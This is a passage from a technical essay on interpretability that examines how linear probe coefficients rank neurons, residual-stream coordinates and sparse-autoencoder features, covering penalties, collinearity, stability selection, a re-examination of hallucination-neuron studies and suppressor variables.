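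A standard deviation describes rarely active neurons badly. A neuron that is always +1 or −1, equally often, has a standard deviation of 1, and one that is 0 on 99% of texts and 10 on the rest has nearly the same. If both have a coefficient of 0.5, standardizing ranks them equally. But the first neuron shifts every score by half a point, while the second adds five points to a few scores and nothing to the rest. An auditor looking for a rare behaviour would care about that difference. *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) argues that linear classifiers are vulnerable to unequal variance, but also that a neuron's variance, which standardizing erases, may be a sign of its importance.

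### Rotating the coordinates

Rescaling keeps the same units and changes their size. A researcher can also replace the units with combinations of them. Take two coordinates x_1 and x_2 and define new ones by turning the axes 45 degrees:

u = (x_1 + x_2)/√2 and v = (x_1 − x_2)/√2.

A probe that scores texts by x_1 alone has coefficients (1, 0). Because x_1 = (u + v)/√2, the same probe has coefficients (0.71, 0.71) on the new coordinates u and v. Each text's score is unchanged, but the concept that seemed to be in one unit now seems to be shared equally between two. In Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream, a random rotation would turn a single coefficient of 1 into 4,096 coefficients with a typical size of 1/64. Conversely, for any probe, there is a rotation that leaves only one nonzero coefficient.

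An L2 penalty is the same for these descriptions because the sum of squared coefficients is 1 before and after the rotation. Training on the rotated coordinates therefore gives the rotated version of the old probe, with identical predictions. This holds only if the researcher doesn't standardize each coordinate before the fit, since the old and new coordinates have different standard deviations. An L1 penalty is 1 for (1, 0) and 1.41 for (0.71, 0.71). Training with it after a rotation generally gives a different probe, because the penalty favours directions that line up with whichever coordinates the researcher chose. A short list of coordinates from an L1 probe is evidence of a concept's location only if there is an independent reason to think that those coordinates are the model's own.

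For the residual stream, that reason is weak. In models built like Llama, each layer applies matrices to the stream after a normalization that depends on the stream's length. Rotating the stream doesn't change its length, so if the normalization's per-coordinate factors are first merged into the matrices, rotating all the matrices to match leaves the model's outputs unchanged. The architecture therefore doesn't single out the coordinates. Training evidently does to some extent, since a few coordinates have enormous values on every text, but that doesn't mean the coordinates correspond to concepts.

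Neurons are not an arbitrary choice of unit, because the model applies its nonlinear function to each one separately. Mixing two neurons before that step would change what the model computes. A neuron's scale is still partly arbitrary.

Even so, a fixed set of neurons needn't match the concepts one would like to find. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) prove that a network trained to classify examples, if it has enough neurons, recovers the underlying variables that are relevant to the labels, but in general only as linear mixtures. Their proof that each neuron matches one variable requires further assumptions, including non-negative activations, a penalty on large activations and exactly as many neurons as variables. In their simulations, every version of the network recovered the variables at least as mixtures, but only networks with non-negative outputs, trained on sparse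 data, came to have one variable per neuron, and they did so slowly. Language models don't meet all of these conditions, so the theorem shows how single-concept neurons could arise but doesn't imply that a given model has them.

### Are neurons the right units?

The main argument against ranking neurons is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each concept. Suppose two neurons represent three concepts, with activations of (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only one concept is present at a time, a probe with coefficients (−0.5, 0.87) detects the second concept perfectly, giving it a score of 1 and each of the others −0.5. The second neuron ranks first, which is correct about the probe but misleading about the neuron, because the neuron responds just as strongly, in the opposite direction,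 to the third concept.

For years, researchers had good reason to think that real networks were like this. The standard example was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, an automated study at OpenAI found that only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

Cammarata, one of the researchers behind that evidence, now thinks the field misread it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that architectural problems and weak tools had made InceptionV1's neurons look incoherent. In retrained versions with ordinary architectural improvements, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Many responses that seemed unrelated were also extensions of one original function. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came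 to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron *poles* (a neuron's positive or negative activations taken separately) had one main function, and about another 7% had two related functions.

Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation can be and still be included. Chris Potts of Stanford University dismissed it as little more than a hunch, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models.

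In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) published better-controlled evidence in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to a model's output, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

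A neuron can have a clear function without matching the category that a researcher has labelled, which matters when reading probe coefficients. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both in prompts about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and in prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. It counts as clean because it adds only one thing at a time. But in a dataset of harmful requests about hacking and harmless requests about religion, its activity would have two unrelated causes. In a dataset about hacking alone, it might look like a cybercrime neuron.

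Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. If deception is like this, a list of units could miss most of the mechanism even if every unit on it were interpretable.

Other work supports neurons on different grounds. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced circuits, the sets of components that together produce a behaviour, and found neurons to be as sparse a basis as SAE features. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) suggests that concepts share directions in the residual stream, where space is scarce, but not among the neurons, where the interference would create too much noise. This would explain both the older and the newer evidence, but the argument rests on toy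 models and general considerations. Tigges and colleagues, who defend neurons as units, also acknowledge that some are genuinely polysemantic (responsive to several unrelated concepts).

On balance, neurons are much better for ranking than residual-stream coordinates, and better than most researchers believed in 2025, but this doesn't make the coefficients themselves more trustworthy. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons for detecting harmful text without fitting any probe, by examining what activated them and what they added to the output. These neurons generally did better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Readable neurons can therefore be found without coefficients, though a trained probe still seems to use information that a handful of such neurons lacks.

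An ordinary linear probe has one coefficient per neuron, so it must treat a negative activation as the opposite of a positive one. Cammarata's poles also remove this limitation. Suppose a neuron is +1 on half of the deceptive texts, −1 on the other half and 0 on all honest texts. Its average is the same in both classes, and a linear probe gives it a coefficient of zero. Splitting its activation into a positive part and a negative part creates two units, each with a positive coefficient, that together identify deception perfectly. The split moves the neuron from the bottom of the ranking to the top without changing the model.

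### Features from sparse autoencoders

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on SAE features with probes on raw activations, using scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and shifts between training and test data. The SAE probes did better on some datasets but had no consistent advantage over ordinary methods. If SAE features separated concepts as intended, one might expect such an advantage, at least when examples are few.

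The result is stronger evidence against the practical value of SAEs for detection than against using SAE features as units to rank. An SAE approximates the activation vector h as Dz, where D is the dictionary and z contains the feature activations. Any probe on h with coefficient vector w therefore has an approximate equivalent on the features, in which feature j gets the coefficient w·d_j, where d_j is its column in D. We would expect the two probes to have similar accuracy because they use nearly the same information. The value of a ranking depends on whether the features are the model's own or a product of the autoencoder.

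The answer depends partly on the L0 setting, the average number of features active on a token. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial data from five known features, one of which was correlated with each of the other four. On average, two features were active. An autoencoder with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. With an L0 of 1.8, the four units that should have represented only the other features each also represented part of the correlated feature, even though training had started from the correct solution.

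Training favours this mistake because mixing features improves reconstruction. In a larger simulation with 50 features, the correct L0 was 11. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso forced it down to 5, the mixed features had a reconstruction error of 2.73, against 4.88 for the true ones. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low. In Gemma-2-2b, the L0 their method recommends coincided with the best performance on probing tasks, so a badly chosen L0 may explain some of the disappointing results with SAE probes. This matters for a coefficient ranking because a feature labelled "threats" may also partly represent other things that tend to occur alongside threats.

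Even with a correct dictionary, the same activation vector can be described using different active features. Suppose the dictionary contains the columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and the autoencoder allows up to two active features. It can write the vector (1, 1) as the sum of columns one and two, or as 1.41 times column three. If harmful texts produce (1, 1) and harmless ones (0, 0), a probe trained on the first description puts all its weight on features one and two, while a probe trained on the second puts it all on feature three. Some methods for selecting SAE features multiply each coefficient by the feature's typical activation, but this cannot reconcile the two rankings, because the top features in each have zero activation in the other description.

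Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that, in general, two encoders can share a dictionary, reconstruct the data equally well and still activate different features. They also show that this can't happen when, roughly, reconstruction is accurate, no two features always occur together, and no combination of features that occurs in the data nearly cancels out. The three columns above fail the last condition, because the first plus the second minus 1.41 times the third is exactly zero. A modified autoencoder designed around these conditions was more stable across training runs than the standard one and reconstructed activations better.

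Stability of this kind means only that repeated training gives the same features, not that the language model uses them. But the claim that a concept is located in a feature requires at least this stability, and resampling the probe's training texts doesn't test for it. To make that claim, an auditor has to retrain the autoencoder from a different random start, match the old and new features by their dictionary columns, refit the probe and check whether the same features rank highest.

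## How correlated units share or lose weight

When two units rise and fall together, a probe gets almost the same information from either, so the training examples barely constrain how it divides a coefficient between them. The split depends mostly on the penalty, even after the researcher has chosen the units and standardized them. Statisticians call strong correlation among predictors *collinearity* and have mostly studied it in regressions that minimise squared error. There, regression with an L1 penalty is called the *lasso*, with an L2 penalty *ridge regression*, and with no penalty *ordinary least squares*. These can be worked out by hand, unlike a logistic probe, but the ambiguity is the same in both settings because both losses depend on the coefficients only through the scores.

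### Two near-duplicates

Suppose two units, A and B, and the label are all standardized. A and B have a correlation of 0.95 with each other, and A correlates 0.60 with the label while B correlates 0.58. The loss is half the average squared error plus a penalty, which is λ(|w_A| + |w_B|) for the lasso and (λ/2)(w_A² + w_B²) for ridge regression.

Without a penalty, the best coefficients leave an error that is uncorrelated with both units, which gives two equations:

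w_A + 0.95w_B = 0.60

0.95w_A + w_B = 0.58

The solution is w_A = (0.60 − 0.95 × 0.58)/(1 − 0.95²) = 0.049/0.0975, or about 0.50, and w_B = (0.58 − 0.95 × 0.60)/0.0975 = 0.010/0.0975, or about 0.10. The two units predict almost equally well, but A's coefficient is about five times B's.

A ridge penalty with λ = 1 adds w_A to the left side of the first equation and w_B to the left side of the second. The solution becomes w_A = 0.649/3.0975 ≈ 0.21 and w_B = 0.590/3.0975 ≈ 0.19.

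In a lasso fit, a unit with a positive coefficient must have a correlation of exactly λ with the remaining error, and a unit with a coefficient of zero may have at most λ. If λ = 0.2 and B's coefficient is zero, then w_A = 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40. B's correlation with the remaining error is then 0.58 − 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.20, the most it can be for B's coefficient to stay at zero. B's coefficient is also zero under any stronger penalty. Under a weaker one it is positive, and at λ = 0.1 the coefficients are 0.45 for A and 0.05 for B.

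| Method | A | B | A after the swap | B after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Lasso, λ = 0.2 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Elastic net, both penalties | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

In the last two columns, the two label correlations are swapped, so that A has 0.58 and B has 0.60, and every ranking reverses. A reader could still see from the ridge or elastic net coefficients that the two units are close, but the lasso drops A, the unit that had looked like the carrier of the concept.

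Adding and subtracting the two equations shows where the large gap comes from. Write ρ for the correlation between the units and r_A and r_B for their correlations with the label, and set λ to zero for ordinary least squares. Then

w_A + w_B = (r_A + r_B)/(1 + ρ + λ)

w_A − w_B = (r_A − r_B)/(1 − ρ + λ)

Without a penalty, the gap of 0.02 between the label correlations is divided by 0.05, which makes it 20 times larger. With λ = 1, it is divided by 1.05 and hardly changes. The sum of the two weights varies much less. At these settings, ridge regression and the lasso both give the pair a total weight of 0.40, and their scores correlate at 0.99 across examples, so a researcher couldn't use accuracy to decide which way of splitting the weight to believe.

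A swap is less likely with more examples. For these values, the standard error of the difference between the two label correlations is about 0.25/√n with n examples. With 200 examples it is 0.018, so if the true correlations are 0.60 and 0.58, about one sample in eight would show them in the wrong order. With 2,000 examples it is 0.006 and a reversal would be very rare, although a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons may have many pairs whose label correlations are closer than these. The right check is to test the difference between the correlations directly. *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?*, a comparison of such tests, describes as malpractice the common habit of testing each correlation separately and comparing the outcomes.

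### Larger groups

A real unit may have many near-copies rather than one. Zou and Hastie (2005) show in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* that the elastic net, like the L2 penalty, gives exact copies equal coefficients, while the L1 penalty (the lasso) does not determine how the weight is split between them. When predictors are highly correlated but not identical, the lasso tends to keep one from the group, and small variations in the sample determine which.

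Zou and Hastie designed the elastic net to keep such groups together. They prove that if two units have coefficients of the same sign, the coefficients differ by at most √(2(1 − ρ))/λ₂ times the size of the label vector, where ρ is the correlation between the units and λ₂ is the strength of the L2 penalty. For the pair above, the bound is 0.32 and the actual difference is 0.02, so the bound is loose, but it shrinks to zero as ρ approaches 1. In one of their simulations, 15 of 40 predictors were relevant, in three groups of five near-copies. The elastic net typically kept 16 predictors and the lasso kept 11.

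The lasso also can't select more predictors than there are examples. On a leukaemia dataset with 7,129 genes and 38 training patients, it could have kept at most 38 genes, while the elastic net kept 45. For probes, this limit matters less than the lasso's arbitrary choice within groups of correlated units, because the published lists of selected units are much shorter than the number of examples.

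When correlated units share weight, each unit's coefficient can understate how strongly that unit correlates with the label. Suppose ten units are exact copies, each correlating 0.60 with the label, and an eleventh unit, uncorrelated with them, correlates 0.20. Ridge regression gives each copy a coefficient of 0.60/(10 + λ) and the eleventh unit 0.20/(1 + λ).

| Penalty λ | Each of the ten copies | The eleventh unit |
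|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.055 | 0.100 |
| 3.5 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| 10 | 0.030 | 0.018 |

The weakest of the eleven predictors ranks first with a penalty of 1, because it doesn't share its weight with any other unit, but ranks last with a penalty of 10. The probe performs almost equally well under both penalties, and its score correlates with the label at 0.63 and 0.61 respectively. An auditor who used an L2 probe with a mild penalty would therefore tend to overlook concepts that the model stores in many correlated units.

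As the L2 penalty grows further, correlations among the units stop mattering, and each standardized unit's coefficient becomes proportional to its own correlation with the label. Zou and Hastie note that the elastic net has the same limit, apart from a threshold that removes the weakest predictors. In their prostate cancer example, cross-validation chose an L2 penalty so strong that the elastic net in effect scored each predictor separately. So depending on the L2 penalty, a coefficient ranking may favor units that add information beyond the others, units that predict well individually, or some mix of the two. Papers often mention the penalty only in passing.

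Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *Decodability is Not Causality*, with a logistic probe for truth on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They fitted the probe without a penalty and with three penalties of increasing strength, and training accuracy stayed between 0.980 and 1.000. For each penalty, the table compares the 30 features with the largest weights to the top 30 from the unpenalised probe. The overlap is given as the *Jaccard index*, the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across both lists.

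| C (smaller means a stronger penalty) | Overlap with the unpenalised probe | Shared features out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.62 | 23 |
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 18 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 4 |

Tiwari and colleagues concluded that the features this probe relies on aren't well defined unless one picks an arbitrary penalty, and they left the probe out of their main analysis. These accuracies are on the training data, so they don't show that all four probes would do equally well on new statements. The unpenalised list is also a questionable reference point, because when the examples are perfectly separable, the probe's coefficients depend partly on when the software stopped. But the lists at C = 1.0 and C = 0.01 disagree whatever the reference point, since their overlaps with the third list are so different.

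### When the lasso finds the right units

More data helps with a near-tie between two units, but doesn't always help with larger sets of units. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, worked out when the lasso, given enough examples, recovers the true predictors, meaning those with non-zero coefficients in the equation that generated the label. For a probe, the nearest equivalent is the set of units in the best possible linear predictor, which may not be the units the language model uses.

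The lasso recovers the true set of units if the *irrepresentable condition* holds and, apart from a technicality, only then. The condition is based on an ordinary regression that predicts the activation of a unit outside the true set from the activations of the units inside it. Each coefficient is multiplied by 1 if that true unit's own effect on the label is positive and by −1 if it is negative. The sum of these products must lie strictly between −1 and 1 for every outside unit.

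Zhao and Yu illustrate the condition with three predictors. The first two are independent, and the third is a blend of them:

x_3 = (2/3)x_1 + (2/3)x_2 + (1/3)e, where e is independent noise.

If the label is 2x_1 + 3x_2 plus noise, the sum for x_3 is 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3, and the condition fails. The covariance of x_3 with the label is 3.33, against 2 for x_1 and 3 for x_2, so the lasso selects x_3, the irrelevant predictor, first. In a simulation with 1,000 observations, weakening the penalty never removed it. If the label is −2x_1 + 3x_2 instead, the sum is −2/3 + 2/3 = 0, and the lasso selects x_1 and x_2, the correct pair.

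In a model, x_3 could be a neuron that responds to threats in general, while x_1 and x_2 respond to threats of violence and threats of blackmail. Even if the best predictor of the label uses only the two specific neurons, an L1 probe may rank the general one first, however many prompts the researcher collects. A unit's appearance on the probe's list therefore isn't evidence that it contributes anything beyond the other units. This is arguably a minor problem, since the general neuron predicts the label better than either specific neuron alone.

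With only two predictors, the condition always holds unless their correlation reaches 1, so the reversal in the earlier example comes from a shortage of data. The condition is hard to meet with many predictors. Zhao and Yu drew random correlation matrices for 256 predictors and found that the condition held in 19.5% of them when an eighth of the predictors were relevant, and in none when a quarter were. These percentages don't apply to language models, whose activations don't have random correlation matrices. Zhao and Yu also show that the condition holds if all correlations are smaller than 1/(2q − 1), where q is the number of relevant predictors. For nine relevant neurons the limit is 1/17, or about 0.06, far below the correlations that Cavus and colleagues found around their hallucination neurons.

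The same condition matters for sparse autoencoders, because representing each activation vector with a few active features is much the same problem as the lasso, with dictionary columns in place of predictors. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that the condition necessarily fails for the large dictionaries used with language models. They add an L2 term to make feature selection more stable, but acknowledge that it also shrinks activations and groups features, which can make the features harder to interpret. If they are right, a ranking of SAE features from an L1 probe depends on two unstable selections, one when the autoencoder encodes the text and another when the probe is fitted to the features.

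*The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Tibshirani, 2012) shows that if the predictors have a continuous distribution, the lasso solution is unique with probability one, even when predictors outnumber examples. Repeating the fit on the same data would then give the same list of selected predictors, provided the software runs until it converges. The list is still arbitrary in the sense that slightly different data would have given another. Exact non-uniqueness can still arise with SAE features, which are zero on most texts. If two features are active on the same single training text and no other, they become identical once standardized, and the data give no basis for choosing between them.

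### Stability selection

One remedy is to repeat the selection on different parts of the data and keep the units that are selected often. *Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008) turned this into a method with an error guarantee. The researcher fits the lasso to a random half of the examples, records which predictors are selected, and repeats this about 100 times. Each predictor's score is the share of fits in which it was selected, and the researcher keeps the predictors that score above a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

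Let p be the number of predictors, q the average number selected per fit and π the threshold. Under certain assumptions, the expected number of irrelevant predictors on the final list is at most

q² / ((2π − 1)p).

For the 348,160 neurons of Gemma 3 4B and a threshold of 0.9, a researcher could let each fit select up to about 528 neurons and still expect at most one irrelevant neuron on the final list. This bound mainly assumes that all irrelevant predictors are interchangeable as far as selection goes. Meinshausen and Bühlmann concede that this assumption is stronger than they would like, though the bound held up well in their tests. The assumption is unlikely to hold for neurons, since some irrelevant neurons will be closely correlated with relevant ones and others won't.

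They tried the method on 115 bacterial samples with the activity of 4,088 genes, after scrambling all but six of the genes so that only those six could be related to the outcome. The ordinary lasso, with its penalty chosen by cross-validation, selected 14 scrambled genes. With stability selection, four of the six unscrambled genes stood out from the rest. A variant that also randomizes each gene's penalty separated all six. This variant doesn't need the irrepresentable condition, but the theorem behind it requires that no small set of predictors be close to redundant, and exact copies violate that requirement.

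The basic method does worst when units are redundant. If two units are equally good proxies for the same signal, the lasso selects each about half the time, so neither passes a threshold of 0.6. With ten such units, each one's score falls to about 0.1. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, prove a version of this "vote splitting" for two proxies and show it in a simulation with 200 observations and 100 predictors. Ten predictors each had a correlation of 0.9 with a strong hidden cause, ten others had weak effects of their own, and 80 were noise. Any of the first ten would have been the best single predictor, but many of the weak predictors had higher selection scores.

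Stability selection guards against accidental selections but can miss concepts that the model represents redundantly. A unit that passes is a reliable predictor when the probe can also use the other units. A unit that fails may be useless, or it may carry the same information as many other units, and the score alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

Repeated probe fits can select similar lists of units. In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) trained L1 probes to tell AI-written text from human text, using BERT's 9,216 residual-stream coordinates at one token position. They had 7,500 texts for each of six text generators, or nearly one text per coordinate. Across fifteen fits per generator, the lists of selected coordinates had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.67 to 0.76, and between 45 and 62 coordinates appeared in at least 80% of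 the fits. These overlaps are somewhat inflated, because any two fits shared most of their training texts and Blicharz and Grunwald had chosen the penalty and the number of texts to maximise stability. They are still well above what we would expect if the probes chose among coordinates mostly by chance.

They then took an L2 probe trained on all the coordinates and replaced the selected ones with their average values. The probe kept most of its accuracy, so the remaining coordinates held enough of the signal. Even a very stable list of selected coordinates can therefore fail the test for locating a concept.

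### The hallucination neurons re-examined

Cavus and colleagues brought several of these checks together in their re-examination of *H-Neurons*. They used two models, Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical model of the same family, and three sets of questions: trivia (TriviaQA), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and questions that people had typed into a search engine (NQ-Open). They propose five diagnostics as a minimum standard for claims that a behaviour sits in a few neurons:

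1. *Correlation.* For each selected neuron, find the highest correlation with any unselected one. It is a warning sign if more than about 30% of the selected neurons have a partner above 0.7.
2. *Resampling.* Repeat the selection on at least five bootstrap samples, drawn from the training data with replacement. An average Jaccard overlap below 0.7 is a warning sign.
3. *Change of penalty.* Fit an L2 probe and take its top neurons, as many as the L1 probe selected. It is a warning sign if the L2 list contains fewer than half of the L1 neurons.
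4. *Control intervention.* Compare the effect of scaling the selected neurons with that of scaling random neurons from the same layers.
5. *Other data and models.* Repeat the whole selection elsewhere. An overlap at or near zero is a warning sign.

The first three gave these results for Gemma 3 4B. The trivia list comes from a second run, which selected ten neurons instead of the nine selected in the first run.

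| Questions | Neurons selected | With a partner above 0.7 | Bootstrap overlap | Also on the L2 list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 1 (10%) |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 2 (25%) |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0 |

All three sets of neurons fail all three tests, although BioASQ only narrowly misses the resampling threshold. Two lists of ten neurons with an overlap of 0.47 share about six neurons.

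The diagnostics aren't equally strong evidence. A correlation of 0.7 is much weaker than the 0.95 in the earlier example. Two neurons correlated at 0.7 share only about half their variance, so one can't replace the other, and the 19 of 22 neurons with such a partner don't necessarily belong to tight clusters. Cavus and colleagues also don't report how many randomly chosen neurons would have a partner above 0.7. Some of the correlation may come from the contribution score, which divides the scores of all neurons in a layer by the same number, the length of the layer's whole output. The BioASQ results show that the first two diagnostics can disagree, since every selected neuron there had a correlated partner but the selection was the most stable of the three.

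Cavus and colleagues attribute the disagreement between the L1 and L2 lists to correlated neurons, which would be expected to produce it. The two penalties also respond differently to differences in scale, so correlation may not be the whole explanation. Whatever the cause, a claim about particular neurons is weak if it depends on which of two standard penalties was used.

Comparing the datasets gives a more direct argument against location. The trivia and biomedical lists shared four neurons, and the trivia and NQ-Open lists shared one. Four is vastly more than chance would produce among 348,160 neurons. The biomedical and NQ-Open lists shared none, and yet the probe trained on NQ-Open separated right from wrong answers to the biomedical questions with an AUC of 0.809. Its neurons evidently weren't the only ones that could do that job, since the probe trained on the biomedical questions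 themselves had selected entirely different ones. (At its default cut-off the NQ-Open probe did little better than guessing, so it would have needed recalibrating before use.)

Neuron 4146 in layer 16 was on both Gemma's and MedGemma's lists for biomedical questions, and on Gemma's list for trivia. Cavus and colleagues don't claim that this neuron is special, because it may only represent a group of correlated neurons. They suggest switching it off alone as a follow-up, but they didn't run that experiment.

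The intervention results are weaker than the paper's summary of them. Setting nine selected neurons to zero lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia by 2.4 percentage points, from 49.6% to 47.2%. Zeroing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so disturbing any neurons in those layers could account for 1.4 of the 2.4 points. In MedGemma, zeroing seven selected neurons lowered accuracy on biomedical questions from 48.6% to 47.7%, while zeroing random neurons raised it to 50.4%. Cavus and colleagues conclude that the effects are statistically significant and exceed the random baseline, but their test compared the altered model with the unaltered one, not with the random control. The drop in accuracy is also puzzling. If these neurons drove hallucination, one might expect zeroing them to raise accuracy, although the model might have declined to answer more often, which was scored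 as an error. Doubling the neurons' activity also lowered accuracy slightly in both models.

Cavus and colleagues acknowledge most of the study's limits. They tested two closely related models, so the findings may not extend to Llama, Qwen or Mistral. The lists in the main runs had only two to nine neurons, so a change of one neuron can shift the percentage overlap a lot. They chose the thresholds by judgement and call for a systematic study of them. They didn't check whether the interventions damaged the models' general abilities. They also suggest a better control for the fourth diagnostic, scaling unselected neurons that correlate highly with the selected ones, but leave it for future work. That control would have directly tested whether the selected neurons are special. They aren't if the correlated neurons have the same effect on behaviour, but if the correlated neurons have no effect,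 the L1 probe has picked out something that correlation misses.

### Is one representative enough?

Someone using such a list might reply that this matters little. If several neurons carry the same signal and the probe selects one of them, that neuron still gives useful access to the signal, and the others are unnecessary.

The reply is largely right for detection. *NeuroActiSep* (2026), a method for detecting hallucinations from feed-forward neurons, compared selected neurons with 250 random sets of the same size from the same layers. On trivia questions, the selected neurons beat the average random set at every size from 4 to 256. In other tests, the advantage disappeared above 64 neurons for Mistral and 128 for Llama. The paper recommends treating the selected neurons as "efficient coordinates" for a compact detector, not as the only neurons with information about hallucination. Wang,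 Qiu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern for grammatical errors in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, where the lasso's choice of neurons mattered most when it selected the fewest.

Even a probe used only for detection can do better than rely on a single representative of a correlated group. In Faletto and Bien's simulation, each of the ten stand-ins had a correlation of 0.90 with the hidden cause. Because their noise is independent, the average of all ten has a correlation of 0.99 with it. A single representative can also fail on new texts, where the units may no longer be correlated. For example, two neurons may be correlated on trivia questions because both respond to obscure names, while only one of them still tracks errors on medical questions. Trivia data alone give an L1 probe no basis for selecting that neuron.

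The reply is much less convincing for editing, because units with correlated activations can have different effects. A and B may write quite different things to the residual stream, or B may merely respond to A's output. An edit to the representative can therefore fail because the model doesn't use that unit or because a redundant copy takes over. Inspecting only the representative by hand is similarly limited, since the neighbours it stands for may have other functions.

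### Ranking groups

If the data can identify a group of units but not a unit within it, ranking groups makes sense. If we replace A and B in the earlier example with their average, standardized again, that average correlates 0.598 with the label, and the lasso with λ = 0.2 gives it a coefficient of 0.398. Swapping A's and B's correlations with the label changes neither number, so averaging removes the instability.

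Faletto and Bien apply the idea to stability selection. The researcher sorts the predictors into clusters by correlation, then counts how often the lasso selects *at least one* member of each cluster. Two perfect stand-ins that each scored 0.5 now have a joint score near 1. Meinshausen and Bühlmann had already mentioned this way of counting. For prediction, Faletto and Bien average the members of a selected cluster, and one of their schemes gives more weight to those that the lasso selected more often. *Correlated variables in regression* (2012) also clusters the predictors before fitting anything, but then either runs the lasso on one representative per cluster or uses the *group lasso*, a penalty that keeps or drops whole clusters.

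Replacing a cluster with an average or another single representative works best when its members contribute in the same direction. *Correlated variables in regression* warns that representatives detect a cluster poorly when the coefficients inside it cancel. Suppose, as an extreme case, that A and B again correlate at 0.95, but A correlates at 0.1 with the label and B at −0.1. Their average has no correlation with the label. Ordinary least squares, however, gives them coefficients of 2 and −2, and together they explain 40% of the label's variance, because the concept is in the small difference between them. A ranking of groups by their averages would put this pair last. The group lasso could keep the pair because it gives each member its own coefficient, but it works poorly on large clusters.

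Forming the clusters takes judgement too. Correlation isn't transitive, so A and C may be uncorrelated even if each correlates with B at 0.7. A rule that links any two neurons above 0.7 could therefore chain a large part of a layer into one cluster, while a threshold of 0.95 might leave most neurons on their own. Clusters found on one set of prompts may also not appear on another, so an auditor who ranks groups should repeat the clustering on new texts. The auditor should also report how large the groups are, since narrowing a concept down to five neurons is much more informative than narrowing it down to five thousand.

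## Large weights on units that hold no trace of the concept

Correlated units can share weight, and they can also let a probe cancel noise. If one unit responds to the concept and to something irrelevant, and another responds only to the irrelevant thing, the probe can subtract the second from the first. The second unit then gets a large coefficient even though its activation is unrelated to the concept. Statisticians call this kind of unit a *suppressor*.

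Suppose the two hallucination neurons from the earlier example still have a correlation of 0.8 within each class, but only the first is more active on hallucinated answers, again by 1. Their coefficients in the best probe are then 2.78 and −2.22. The second neuron alone now predicts hallucination no better than chance, but including it raises the probe's AUC from 0.76 to 0.88.

### Signal plus noise

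In the simplest case, a signal s measures how strongly the concept is present, and a disturbance d is independent of s. Both have mean 0 and variance 1. Unit 1 is s + d and unit 2 is d. For example, unit 1 might respond both to harmful intent and to alarming words, and unit 2 only to alarming words. In a dataset like XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts contain the same alarming words, unit 2 alone would be almost useless for predicting the label. Careful dataset design can therefore create suppressors like unit 2, because it turns a misleading cue into noise that a probe can subtract.

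Unit 1 has a variance of 2, unit 2 has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. Their covariances with s are 1 and 0. The best coefficients without a penalty satisfy

2w₁ + w₂ = 1

w₁ + w₂ = 0,

so w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1. The score is (s + d) − d = s, a perfect readout, and the two units tie in a coefficient ranking. Standardizing the units changes the coefficients to 1.41 and −1, and collecting more examples changes nothing.

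Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) give this example in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, which they wrote for neuroscientists who habitually read a classifier's weights as a map of the brain. They warn that a surgeon who relied on such a map might cut the wrong areas and miss the right ones. The sign of the coefficient doesn't identify a suppressor either. If unit 2 were −d, its coefficient would be +1, and a rule that keeps only positive coefficients would keep it.

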